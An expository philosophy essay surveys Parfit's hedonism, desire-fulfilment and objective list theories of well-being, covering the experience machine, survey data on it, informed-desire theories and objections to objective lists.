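# Parfit's three theories of well-being: hedonism, desire-fulfilment and the objective list

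## What did Parfit ask, and is pleasure the whole answer?

A theory of well-being is an account of what is good for a person in itself. Philosophers have argued over this since Plato, but the way they now sort the answers comes largely from "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", a ten-page appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked what would be best for someone, or most in their interests, or would make their life go as well as possible for them. He called the subject "self-interest", though most philosophers now call it well-being.

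Parfit asked what makes a life good for the person living it. A woman who ruins her health nursing strangers may live a morally admirable and meaningful life, and we can still ask whether that life is good for her. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, also distinguishes intrinsic goods, which make a life better in themselves, from instrumental goods, which make it better only through their effects. Clean water is good for people and house fires are bad for them, but only because of what they lead to. Parfit was asking about intrinsic goods.

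Parfit distinguished three kinds of answer. Hedonism is the view that only pleasant experience is intrinsically good for us and only unpleasant experience is intrinsically bad. The desire-fulfilment theory is that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true, whether or not the person feels or knows it. The objective list theory is that certain things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them.

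The three theories often agree about ordinary cases. All of them can count a close friendship as good for you, but for different reasons. On hedonism, it is good because you enjoy it; on the desire-fulfilment theory, because you want friends and have them; and on the objective list theory, because friendship is a good thing to have. The enjoyment, the desire and the friendship usually occur together, so the test cases in this literature tend to be strange ones that separate them.

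### What makes an experience pleasant

Hedonism is attractive because, as Ben Bramble puts it in *The Experience Machine* (2016), many people feel that something with no effect on your experience does not "touch" you. But a hedonist has to explain what pleasure is before claiming that nothing else is good for us. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, tended to treat it as a sensation that varies in intensity and duration. Parfit calls this kind of view Narrow Hedonism. On this view, pleasure and pain are two distinctive kinds of experience, which we know by their feel, as we do nausea.

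Parfit thought it plainly false that all pleasures share a common quality. He could find no such quality in quenching an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy, and knowing that your child is happy. Philosophers call this argument the heterogeneity objection, and it goes back to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

The argument relies on introspection, and some philosophers doubt that introspection can settle the matter. Bramble defends the idea of a common feeling in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (2013), partly by citing work on how poorly people know their own present experience. If that work is right, someone who looks for the common feeling and doesn't find it may have missed it. Shelly Kagan instead suggested in 1992 that pleasantness may be like volume, a dimension along which experiences vary rather than an ingredient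 they contain. A tinkling bell and a honking horn sound nothing alike, yet we can rank both by volume. Ole Martin Moen develops this idea in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*.

Roger Crisp, himself a defender of hedonism, was not convinced. In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) points out that we can hear volume, so we could group the loud tinkle with the loud honk if asked. He could find nothing in pleasant experiences that would let us group them in the same way. He later compared them to colours in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, where he notes that red and blue look very different but are both colours. This comparison seems enough to show that Parfit's argument was too quick, since experiences might belong to one family without sharing a separable part, but it does not explain what makes them members of that family.

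Parfit thought that pleasures have in common our attitude to them. On Preference-Hedonism, an experience is pleasant because, and to the extent that, the person wants it while having it, and a pain is worse the more the person wants it to stop. Parfit took an extreme example from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Sigmund Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to drifting in a confused euphoria. It would be absurd to call the torment pleasant, and Parfit advised against it. A Preference-Hedonist should claim only that Freud's life went better in the clear but agonising state of mind because he preferred it.

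Parfit uses the effects of certain drugs as evidence against the view that some experiences are painful in their own nature. People who take these drugs report that the sensation is unchanged but that they no longer dislike it. We would call such a drug an effective painkiller, which suggests that a pain is bad because we dislike it. Heathwood extends this idea to stepping barefoot on a tack, where the hurt may seem to belong to the sensation because we project our intense dislike onto it. The drug evidence is only suggestive, since a defender of felt qualities can reply that the unpleasantness was always a second feeling, which the drug removes.

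The theory also leaves out some pleasures if it defines a pleasure as an experience that I want to continue. I may enjoy a faint whiff of scent partly because it is brief, and feel sick at the thought of more. Crisp instead defines a pleasure as an experience that I want at the moment I have it, and want because of how it feels. The second condition excludes the acute stress that an artist feels during creative work and wants because she believes it is valuable.

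However we define pleasure, there is an old worry about adding it up. In Crisp's well-known example, a soul waiting in heaven must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn dies at 77 after much success and enjoyment. The oyster has only a mild pleasure, like that of floating drunk in a warm bath, but its life can last as long as the soul likes. If only the total amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's.

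John Stuart Mill answered such worries by arguing that some pleasures are higher in quality, so that no quantity of lower pleasures can make up for them. Critics usually object that this tacitly adds a second good, such as nobility. Crisp thinks a hedonist can avoid this objection. A reader may enjoy the wit of *Pride and Prejudice* in a way that no amount of cold lemonade could match, yet the reading is still good for her only because she enjoys it. But suppose the angel also offers to alter the soul's desires, so that it would want oyster pleasures far more strongly than anything in Haydn's life. On Preference-Hedonism, a stronger desire means a greater pleasure, so the oyster life would then be better, and Crisp accepts this result.

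### The experience machine

The objection that did most to discredit hedonism concerns whether our experiences are real. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you desired. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would not know you were there. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. You would plug in for two years at a time, though in Nozick's 1989 retelling the choice was for life.

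Nozick thought it would be a mistake to enter. We want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain kind of person. And we want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have made. As an argument against hedonism, it runs like this:

1. If hedonism is true, nothing makes a life better or worse for someone except how it feels from the inside.
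2. Life in the machine would feel better from the inside than the life you have now.
3. So if hedonism is true, the machine would be better for you.
4. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, say that they would prefer reality.
5. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself, and the best explanation of that is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
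6. So hedonism is probably false.

Steps 4 and 5 roughly follow the version in slides by Weijers and Nicholls (2018). Some writers had treated the argument as a strict proof, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that caring about something doesn't show that we ought to care about it. Most people care about wealth, for example, but that doesn't show that they should. The argument is more defensible as an inference to the best explanation. It is also open to evidence, since any better explanation of the refusals would undermine it.

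Preference-Hedonism is open to the same objection, even though it is based on desires. On this theory, only desires about features of our lives that we can detect by introspection count. Parfit's example was a person who strongly wants other people not to deceive her. If they deceive her and she never suspects, her state of mind is the same as if they had been honest, so on Preference-Hedonism she has lost nothing, whereas on the Success Theory, a desire-fulfilment theory, she has. The machine is the same kind of deception on a much larger scale. Similarly, if Freud had taken a drug that gave him the illusion of thinking clearly, a Preference-Hedonist would have no grounds for calling the illusion worse than actually thinking clearly.

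If wanting an experience can make it good for me, it is unclear why wanting a real friend can't make the friend good for me. Crisp answers that something is good for a person because it is both an experience and one the person likes. He denies that the restriction to experiences is arbitrary, because hedonism starts from the conviction that only conscious experience can matter to well-being. But Nozick's story gives us reason to doubt that conviction.

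### Why do people refuse?

Most people surveyed say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, 76.9 per cent of the 1,642 who answered the question would not enter or leaned that way, against 13.3 per cent who would (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Dan Weijers gave Nozick's 1974 story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them, about 84 per cent, preferred reality (Weijers 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version of the story and found that 71 per cent preferred reality.

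In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's thought experiment. He asked people to imagine being told that, by mistake, their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to leave. In one version their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum security jail, and only 3 of 24 people chose reality. That figure alone shows little, since few people would choose prison over a pleasant life of any kind. In another version they were really millionaires in Monaco, and the answers split evenly. This result is more telling, because if contact with reality mattered to people as much as Nozick supposed, nearly all of them should have chosen a life that was both real and luxurious.

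De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People choose to stay where they think they already are, whether that is reality or the machine. De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as a second factor in *Reality Doesn't Matter*. But the preference isn't obviously irrational. Unplugging means losing everyone you know, and Basil Smith has argued that wanting to keep your existing relationships may be quite sensible (cited in Weijers 2018, *Experience machine experiments*). The reversed story is also biased, but towards the machine, which is now the status quo.

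Weijers tried to remove the bias. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now pick one for good. Weijers asked participants what would be best for Boris himself, telling them to ignore family, friends and society and to assume that the machine always works. This time 54.5 per cent chose the machine, apparently out of 77 people. A later paper gives the sample as 82, but no whole number of answers out of 82 comes to 54.5 per cent. In an earlier run with slightly different text, 75 of 124 chose the machine.

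Weijers's intermediate versions show roughly what produced the shift of about 40 percentage points from Nozick's story. Removing irrelevant features of the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and the half-and-half history for 12. So attachment to the status quo explains part of the shift, but probably not all of it.

Some of the rest comes from people who answer whether they would enter, rather than whether entering would be better for them. A person can think the machine would be wonderful for her and still refuse for her children's sake. Nozick told readers to set such duties aside, but they don't always manage it. One of Weijers's students wrote of having "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr could not ignore "my husband and son". Others doubted that the machine would work as promised. Weijers found that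 about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story in this way. Löhr found some failure of imagination in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople who did, so philosophical training does not seem to help much.

These results don't show that Weijers's students were hedonists. Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable than his real one, so hedonism clearly favours the machine, yet about 45 per cent chose reality for him. Weijers cautiously concluded that this version of the story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

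### Two lives that feel the same

A cleaner test removes the choice and keeps pleasure constant. Crisp describes a woman, P, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave, kind and loving, runs her own life, and enjoys all of it. Another woman, Q, has lived since birth in an experience machine that gives her a perfect copy of P's experiences. According to hedonism, P and Q have exactly the same level of well-being, a conclusion Crisp admits most of us will recoil from.

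Lin (2015) argues in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that this is the right way to use the machine. It requires only a direct judgement about which of two lives is better for the person who lives it, not a claim about what we value or would choose. Nobody has to give up a familiar life, so attachment to the status quo doesn't affect the judgement. Lin concludes that the machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

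In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked 81 people recruited online about a similar case. This time, Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in real life. Seventy-three said he should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland did not offer the hedonist's answer, "it makes no difference", as an option, but did ask for explanations, and only one of the 73 subjects said they would have chosen it. Weijers and Nicholls raise another difficulty, the "freebie problem". If pleasure is equal on both sides, choosing reality sacrifices no pleasure. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should therefore choose it, so the choice shows only that people are not certain of hedonism. This is a problem for Rowland's question, which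 was about what Boris should do, but less of a problem for Lin's, which is about how good the lives are. Most of Rowland's subjects also do not seem to have been hedging, since they explained that reality matters in itself. Moral judgements may also affect people's answers, as Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect, because P's novel and discoveries benefit other people and Q's do not.

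Crisp defends hedonism more directly by accepting the intuition and explaining it away. People who aim at pleasure tend to miss it, and someone who cares about real achievement for its own sake will usually enjoy life more than someone who keeps checking whether they are enjoying it. So even if hedonism were true, we should expect people to believe firmly that achievement matters in itself, because the belief helps them enjoy life. Crisp adds an evolutionary story, in which hunter-gatherers rewarded the successful with food and esteem and so taught everyone to prize success. That story is weaker because, as Crisp concedes, evolution also shaped our liking for pleasure.

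R's life is like P's but without any enjoyment or suffering. R still writes the novel and makes the discoveries, perhaps from a sense of duty. Crisp doubts that this life is any good for R, and many readers will agree. But this shows at most that achievement is worth nothing to us without enjoyment. It may still add something when enjoyment is present, and Parfit ended the appendix with an idea of this kind. Crisp asks why, if achievement can contribute alongside enjoyment, it cannot contribute on its own. The question seems answerable, since some things have value only in combination.

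So the machine does not refute hedonism, though Crisp claimed only that hedonism is reasonable, not that it is true. The comparison of P and Q still counts against hedonism, and to resist it a hedonist has to argue that a very widespread judgement is an illusion. The experiments do give hedonists some evidence that people rate pleasure very highly. In De Brigard's results, 87 per cent preferred the machine to prison and only 50 per cent preferred it to Monaco. On Rowland's reading, this is what we should expect if many people think that reality is good for us but that a large enough difference in pleasure outweighs it.

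## Is a life good for someone when it fulfils their desires?

A woman who wants real friends does not get them in Nozick's experience machine, however convincing the imitation. On the desire-fulfilment theory, her life there can therefore be worse for her than a life with real friends that feels the same, which hedonism rules out.

The theory also fits the conviction of many philosophers that what is good for a person must be able to appeal to her. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that it must be something she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. Economists had a more practical reason to favour the theory, since people's choices seem to reveal their desires. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes how economists first used preferences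 as evidence of well-being and later came to treat satisfying them as well-being itself.

The simplest desire-fulfilment theory counts some fulfilled desires as good for a person when they are not. Suppose a skier wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her trip. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. The snow fulfils her desire but does her no good. Most desire theorists therefore count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Parfit thought the theory needed further changes.

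### Desires about one's own life

Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. The Unrestricted Theory counts all of a person's desires, so it implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He found this implausible and rejected the theory.

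Parfit's replacement, the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. But people can rephrase almost any desire to seem to be about their own lives. Parfit imagined an exile who cannot communicate with his children and says he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit denied that this desire is really about the exile's life. By analogy, when Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone later cut one more cheek, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. Similarly, on the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of the exile's children and he never hears of it, the death is not bad for him.

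The case is different if the exile tried hard to bring his children up well and failed. Partly because of his mistakes, one child is unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. He never learns any of this. On the Success Theory, his failure is still bad for him, because he wanted to be a successful parent and that desire is about his own life. Parfit then supposed that the children's troubles begin only after the exile dies. If something he never learns about can be bad for him, his being dead should make no difference, since death only makes it certain that he will never know. So a Success Theorist should accept that events after we die can make our lives worse.

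This argument will persuade only people who already think that something can be bad for you even if you never know about it. It also relies on counting desires that a person no longer has, which is not always plausible. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on your fortieth birthday, and then dreading it when the day comes. Making you jump would not benefit you. But Parfit has a reasonable answer, which is that you presumably wanted to skydive only if you still felt like it on the day. A parent, by contrast, would say he wants it to be true even after his death that he was a good parent.

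A more serious problem is that the Success Theory leaves out some ordinary desires. Heathwood describes a fan who wants her team to win. She may care about this as much as anything in her own life, and a win seems good for her, but her desire is about the team. Heathwood suggests counting only desires that the person knows have come true. This includes the team's win and excludes the stranger's recovery, unless Parfit hears about it. But it also means that a spouse's secret affair doesn't harm someone who never finds out, so the theory loses one of its main advantages over Preference-Hedonism.

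T. M. Scanlon doubted that awareness would be enough. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, cites Scanlon's example of a person who has a desire about the chemical composition of a star. It would be odd if her life went better because the star turned out as she hoped, even if she read about it. A few desire theorists accept that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit, if only slightly. No solution has won general agreement.

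### Judging a life you did not choose

Parfit next asked which desires should count when we compare a person's actual life with one they might have had. He imagined choosing between going to a party and staying at home with *King Lear*. If he stays at home and never regrets it, that doesn't show that reading gave him the better evening, because he might never have regretted going to the party either. If a lack of regret were enough to make the chosen evening better, each evening could then be better than the other.

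To avoid the contradiction, we have to judge each possible evening by the desires he would have if it happened, and then compare them. If he would be very glad to have read *King Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gives him the better evening.

This rule has the uncomfortable consequence that a life you would now refuse could be better for you. In a case that Heathwood calls the Brand-New Life, a billionaire offers to move you to a city you dislike, with a career that bores you and friends you would not now choose. You can never go back to your family or your old projects. A drug will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing what you left, so you will fulfil far more of your desires than you do now. Few people would consider the offer. Heathwood would refuse it too, but he accepts that the new life would be better for him. He adds that refusing need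 not be irrational, because Parfit rejected the view that a person's own good is their one supremely rational aim.

The alternative, judging every possible life by the desires you have now, gives worse results. It implies that if you have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine, trying it would be worse for you than your usual dull dinner, even if you would love it.

Some people would regret whichever life they chose. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives an example in which marrying would make you a perfectionist about marriage, and you would wish you had stayed single. If you stayed single, your standards would be lower and you would wish you had married. Parfit's rule avoids contradiction here by comparing the strength of the desires that each life fulfils and frustrates. But those desires belong to two different outlooks, and it is unclear from which standpoint you should compare them.

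### A craving every morning

We also need to know how the fulfilment of single desires determines the value of a whole life. A summative theory gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, depending on the desire's strength, and adds up the numbers. Parfit imagined telling someone who accepts such a theory that he is about to make her life go better. He will inject her with an addictive drug. Every morning she will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give her all of the drug she needs. The craving will become painful only if she waits more than an hour. The injections will be neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of her day will go on as before.

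She would rather not be an addict, but this wish may be much weaker than the craving. To take some invented numbers, suppose the craving has strength 10, her standing wish not to be addicted has strength 5, and we count each of them once a day:

+10 (craving fulfilled) − 5 (wish frustrated) = +5 a day

After a year, her total has risen by 1,825. A summative theory implies that Parfit has done her a great favour, a conclusion he thought was clearly wrong.

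One possible repair is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejected this because it would imply that severe pain is not bad for the person who suffers it. Someone in severe pain has an intense desire to be out of that state. She would prefer not to have this desire, since on Parfit's account the state would not be painful if she didn't mind it. The repair would therefore make us ignore her desire to be out of pain.

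Parfit instead proposed counting only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict already took her cravings into account when she decided that she would rather not be addicted. A global theory counts only this overall preference, so only the −5 remains. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that theories equating well-being with life satisfaction are also global desire theories.

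It is hard to say which desires are global. As a young man, Parfit hoped to become a philosopher. Heathwood notes that few desires seem bigger, yet this one was not about Parfit's whole life. If a desire about part of a life can be global, it is unclear why the desire for this morning's injection isn't. Animals and people who live in the moment may have no global desires, but their lives can still go well or badly. Global theories also make self-sacrifice puzzling. If someone knowingly prefers a life in which she gives up a great deal for others, it seems to follow that this life is best for her. A summative theory allows for self-sacrifice, because she can prefer a life that contains less fulfilment for her.

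Heathwood also doubts that the addiction case is possible. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it and goes on wanting it while it happens, yet she is supposed to feel no pleasure. On Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so the injections would be pleasant. The addiction would then be much like craving a cup of coffee every morning and always getting one, and the wish to be rid of it would resemble the guilt of someone whose strict religious upbringing taught her to disapprove of innocent pleasures.

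Parfit could answer that the addict wants the injection itself, not the experience of having it. But then her craving looks more like a bare urge to act, and many desire theorists now think that such urges don't matter to well-being. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, mentions a person who is strangely disposed to turn on any radio nearby. Turning one on does him no obvious good, because he has no feeling about it either way. If the addict's craving is like this, it should count for 0 instead of 10, and a summative theory also gives −5 a day. So a summative theorist probably has an answer to the addiction case on either reading.

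Parfit's other objection to adding up is a version, within one life, of what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, and it resembles Crisp's choice between Haydn and the oyster. Parfit could have fifty superb years, or an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On a summative theory the long life is better if it is long enough, because every day adds something. Parfit did not believe this, and he thought he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. Heathwood points out that this preference weakens the objection, since a summative theory would subtract for Parfit's constant, frustrated wish to be living the other life. Heathwood also argues directly for the long life. A life twice as long as the fifty years, in which each year is about 95 per cent as good, is surely better. The same step can then be repeated, doubling the length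 each time with another small drop in quality. If each life is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. After about 90 steps, each year is a hundredth as good and the life lasts some 60,000 trillion trillion years. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who accepted a similar conclusion in 1927, thought that people resist it partly because they cannot properly imagine such lengths of time. To block the argument, one has to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, as a few philosophers do. Global desires don't seem to help, because most people would also globally prefer each life to the one before it.

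### What you would want if you knew more

People often want things because they don't know enough about them. Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, though the marriage would be doomed. Ignorance can also prevent a desire, as when someone has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Many philosophers have concluded that our good depends on our informed desires, meaning what we would want if we knew the relevant facts.

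In Sidgwick's classic formula, a person's future good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of every course open to him. What he foresees must not include facts about what is good, or the definition would be circular.

James Griffin noticed that he might want caviar if he knew everything about it, but giving it to him now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Railton's version of the theory avoids this problem by saying that my good is what I would want my actual self to want if I had full and vivid information about my present situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call this imagined version of a person an ideal advisor. Griffin's advisor might love caviar and still recommend something else for Griffin. But the advisor might also despise Griffin's ignorance and wish him ill. We could stipulate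 that the advisor wants only what is good for Griffin, but then we would be using the idea we set out to explain.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) raised deeper problems. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author summarise his objections and ask whether they also undermine a proposal to base an AI's goals on people's informed wishes. One objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible advisors, who may disagree. Another is that we can judge some lives only by living them, but living one may leave us unable to judge another fairly. Sobel therefore considered an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. But remembering a life alongside countless others might be nothing like living it, and the process could drive the advisor mad. An advisor used to such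 a complete existence might also decide that the actual person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that there is no independent viewpoint from which to compare very different lives. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates this with the choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity. Appreciating either life fully requires being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also asked why we should care what such an advisor wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of herself would.

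Norlin replies that Rosati does not quite show that an ideal advisor is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to an advisor with full information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. This seems right, but it means giving up hope of a single authoritative ranking of all her possible lives.

David Enoch questions why a desire theorist should correct people's desires. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if our desires make things good for us, it is unclear what could be wrong with them. Sobel answers that information ensures that we respond to the option as it really is. Someone comparing ice creams might clean her palate between flavours so that she judges the ice cream and not a lingering taste of toothpaste.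 We can see why she does this without assuming that one flavour is already the right answer.

Desire theorists may not need informed desires. Heathwood argues that eating the cherry pie is good in itself for the person who badly wants it, but bad for him overall because the illness it causes frustrates many of his other actual desires, such as his desire not to be in pain. The doomed marriage is bad for the same reason. We can judge the experience of eating the pineapple by the desires he would have while eating it, as with *King Lear* and the party. Lin (2021), who rejects desire theories, also reports in *Philosopher Spotlight* having argued that they don't need idealised desires. This approach seems better, since it handles the usual examples of ignorance without having to describe an ideal advisor.

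But some troubling desires don't come from ignorance. John Rawls imagined someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, and he still prefers to count grass. Parfit also imagined a sadist who, knowing all the alternatives, would most prefer a life of secretly causing other people as much pain as he can. On the Success Theory, these could be the best lives for the two men.

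It is hard to see why fully understanding the alternatives must remove someone's desire for such a life. If we count people as fully informed only when they want worthwhile things, we have assumed that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone desires, which Heathwood calls "closet objectivism". Parfit did not think it enough to reply that no fully informed person actually has this desire. Anyone who agrees that the imagined life would be bad for the person living it has already rejected the theory, even if the theory is never wrong about real people.

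Some desire theorists, including Rawls, accept that such lives can be good for the people who live them. They can add that the sadist's life is morally terrible and the grass-counter's is a waste of talent. This reply is more convincing for the sadist, because our horror at what he does to others may distort our judgement of how well his own life is going. The grass-counter harms nobody, but many people still think he is missing out. Sidgwick thought irrational desires required a different account, on which a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. He assumed that we have good reason to want some things and not others, and Parfit suggested that the things we have good reason to want might be those on an objective list.

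## Are some things good for us whether or not we want them?

On an objective list theory, the grass-counter is missing out even though he has the life he wants. Parfit suggested that the good things might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. The bad things might include betrayal, manipulation, slander, deception, the loss of liberty or dignity, sadistic pleasure, and aesthetic pleasure in something that is in fact ugly. A hedonist would have to count these two pleasures as good for the person who has them.

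These were only examples, and other philosophers' lists differ. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, names loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. Such lists appeal partly because they fit how people ordinarily talk. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, cites the philosopher Guy Fletcher's observation that when people are asked what they want for themselves and their loved ones, they usually name several things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, without supposing that these all come down to one.

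The objective list theory doesn't have to justify telling other people how to live, although it can sound as if it does. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, points out that something can be good for you without anyone else having the right to force it on you. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, compares this with health. Smoking can be bad for you even though nobody should steal your cigarettes.

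### Do we want things because they are good?

Suppose that being deceived is bad for almost everyone, and that almost everyone wants to avoid it. On the Success Theory, it is bad for a person because she wants to avoid it, whereas on the objective list theory, people want to avoid it because it is bad for them.

Parfit saw that this disagreement could remain even if the two theories agreed about every case. The global version of the Success Theory depends on what a person would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts. A list theorist might claim that the most relevant facts are those about what is good or bad for the person, and that anyone who knew them would want the good things and try to avoid the bad ones. The two theories would then always rank lives in the same order.

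A Success Theorist would have to reject this account of why they agree. On her theory, nothing is good or bad for a person independently of that person's preferences, so there are no facts about what is good or bad for us to learn before forming a preference. The relevant facts are all non-evaluative, such as what each life would contain and how it would feel. If someone knows all of these facts and still doesn't mind if people deceive her, deception is bad for her on the list theory but not on the Success Theory.

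The answer need not be the same for everything. Parfit thought pain is probably bad because we dislike it, and not the other way round. He therefore found it plausible that the experiences people want, however bizarre, are usually good for them. He thought people's preferences were more likely to be mistaken about things like achievement and deception, which don't depend only on how life feels. So someone could reasonably accept a desire-based account of pain and an objective account of deception.

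Reichlin treats our desires as evidence of what is good. If nearly everyone wants friendship, and those who have it are glad of it, that suggests friendship is good for us, but wanting it isn't what makes it good. He adds that people may hardly notice their health or freedom until they lose it, and then see that it had been good for them all along. This is weaker evidence against the desire theory than it seems, because a healthy person who never thinks about her health may still want to stay healthy, as her reaction to losing it suggests.

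### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton thought that a person's good must be able to appeal to her, and he called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo illustrates this worry in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* with a woman, Ann, whose job is tedious and feels meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion may be good for most people, but it would be strange to insist that Ann's are good for her in themselves.

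Fletcher answers with a list of goods that nobody could have in full while being indifferent to them all: achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He argues that each partly consists of a favourable attitude. You can't have a friend without feeling some affection, for example, or achieve something without aiming at it. He also avoids the problem of the stranger on whom Parfit took pity, because on his account wanting something is never enough to make it good for you.

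Reichlin finds this answer incomplete. A person may drift into a friendship she never wanted. She now wants her friend to be happy, but that doesn't show that she wants the friendship.

Whether this matters depends on how closely a person has to be connected to her good. If something can be good for a person only when she values that very thing, most theories have a problem. Fanciullo points out that infants, cats and dogs don't seem able to value anything in this way, yet things can clearly be good for them. Fletcher describes an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. Hedonism implies that any pleasure he does feel is good for him, whatever he thinks of it. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) argues that every theory has to allow for some alienation of this sort.

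Fanciullo proposes a looser condition, that something is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling connected with it. Friendship meets this condition, even for someone who doesn't value friendship, because having a friend involves warmth and enjoyment. Knowledge doesn't, because you can know a trivial fact that bores you or a terrible one that drives you mad. On this condition, Parfit's sample list would lose knowledge and probably some other items.

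Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list for a different reason. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, she has usually achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge as well might count the same good twice. Achievement is a harder case for him. R, the joyless novelist in Crisp's example, aimed to write her book and succeeded. If aiming at something counts as a favourable attitude towards it, then R's novel is good for her, and so is each radio that the man with the strange urge turns on. Fletcher's reply therefore works better for friendship and pleasure than for achievement, unless achievement must include some feeling about what one achieves.

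### Why these things and not others?

Some lists include religion, play or virtue, and others leave them out. Critics ask what principle decides, and suspect that there isn't one.

Fletcher replies with a distinction he takes from Crisp. An enumerative theory specifies which things are good for us, and an explanatory theory explains what makes them good. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with the divine command theory, on which acts are wrong because God forbids them. An objective list is enumerative, and so is hedonism, which is a list with one item. If we ask a hedonist why pleasure is good for us, it isn't clear what she can say except that it is. A desire theorist has the same trouble explaining why fulfilled desires are good. Fletcher writes that "all explanation stops somewhere". Rice, quoted by Reichlin, adds that demanding one feature shared by all goods begs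 the question against anyone who thinks there are several basic goods.

This seems a fair reply to the charge that only the list theory ends in unexplained claims. But a longer list needs more such claims. A theorist who lists six basic goods also has to decide how much achievement makes up for the loss of a friend. Fletcher leaves open whether his six goods count equally, and whether a life needs some of them to be good at all. He also sets aside the question of what is bad for us.

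He offers a way to test each item. The test starts with two people who have exactly the same goods, then adds something extra to one person's life, such as a friendship. If she then seems better off, friendship may belong on the list, but if the two seem equally well off, it probably doesn't. The comparison of P with Q, who had the same experiences in a machine, works in much the same way. The test relies on intuition, so people with different intuitions may reach different lists. Fletcher accepts that its results are open to challenge, since the extra item might seem good only because of its usual effects.

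Perfectionism is a more ambitious answer. On this view, things are good for us because they develop or exercise capacities that are central to human nature. Friendship is good for us because we are social animals, knowledge because we are intelligent ones, and autonomy because we can make our own decisions. This would explain what the items on the list have in common and give us a reason to leave others out. But human beings also have a capacity for cruelty, and a perfectionist needs a way to exclude it without assuming which capacities are worth developing.

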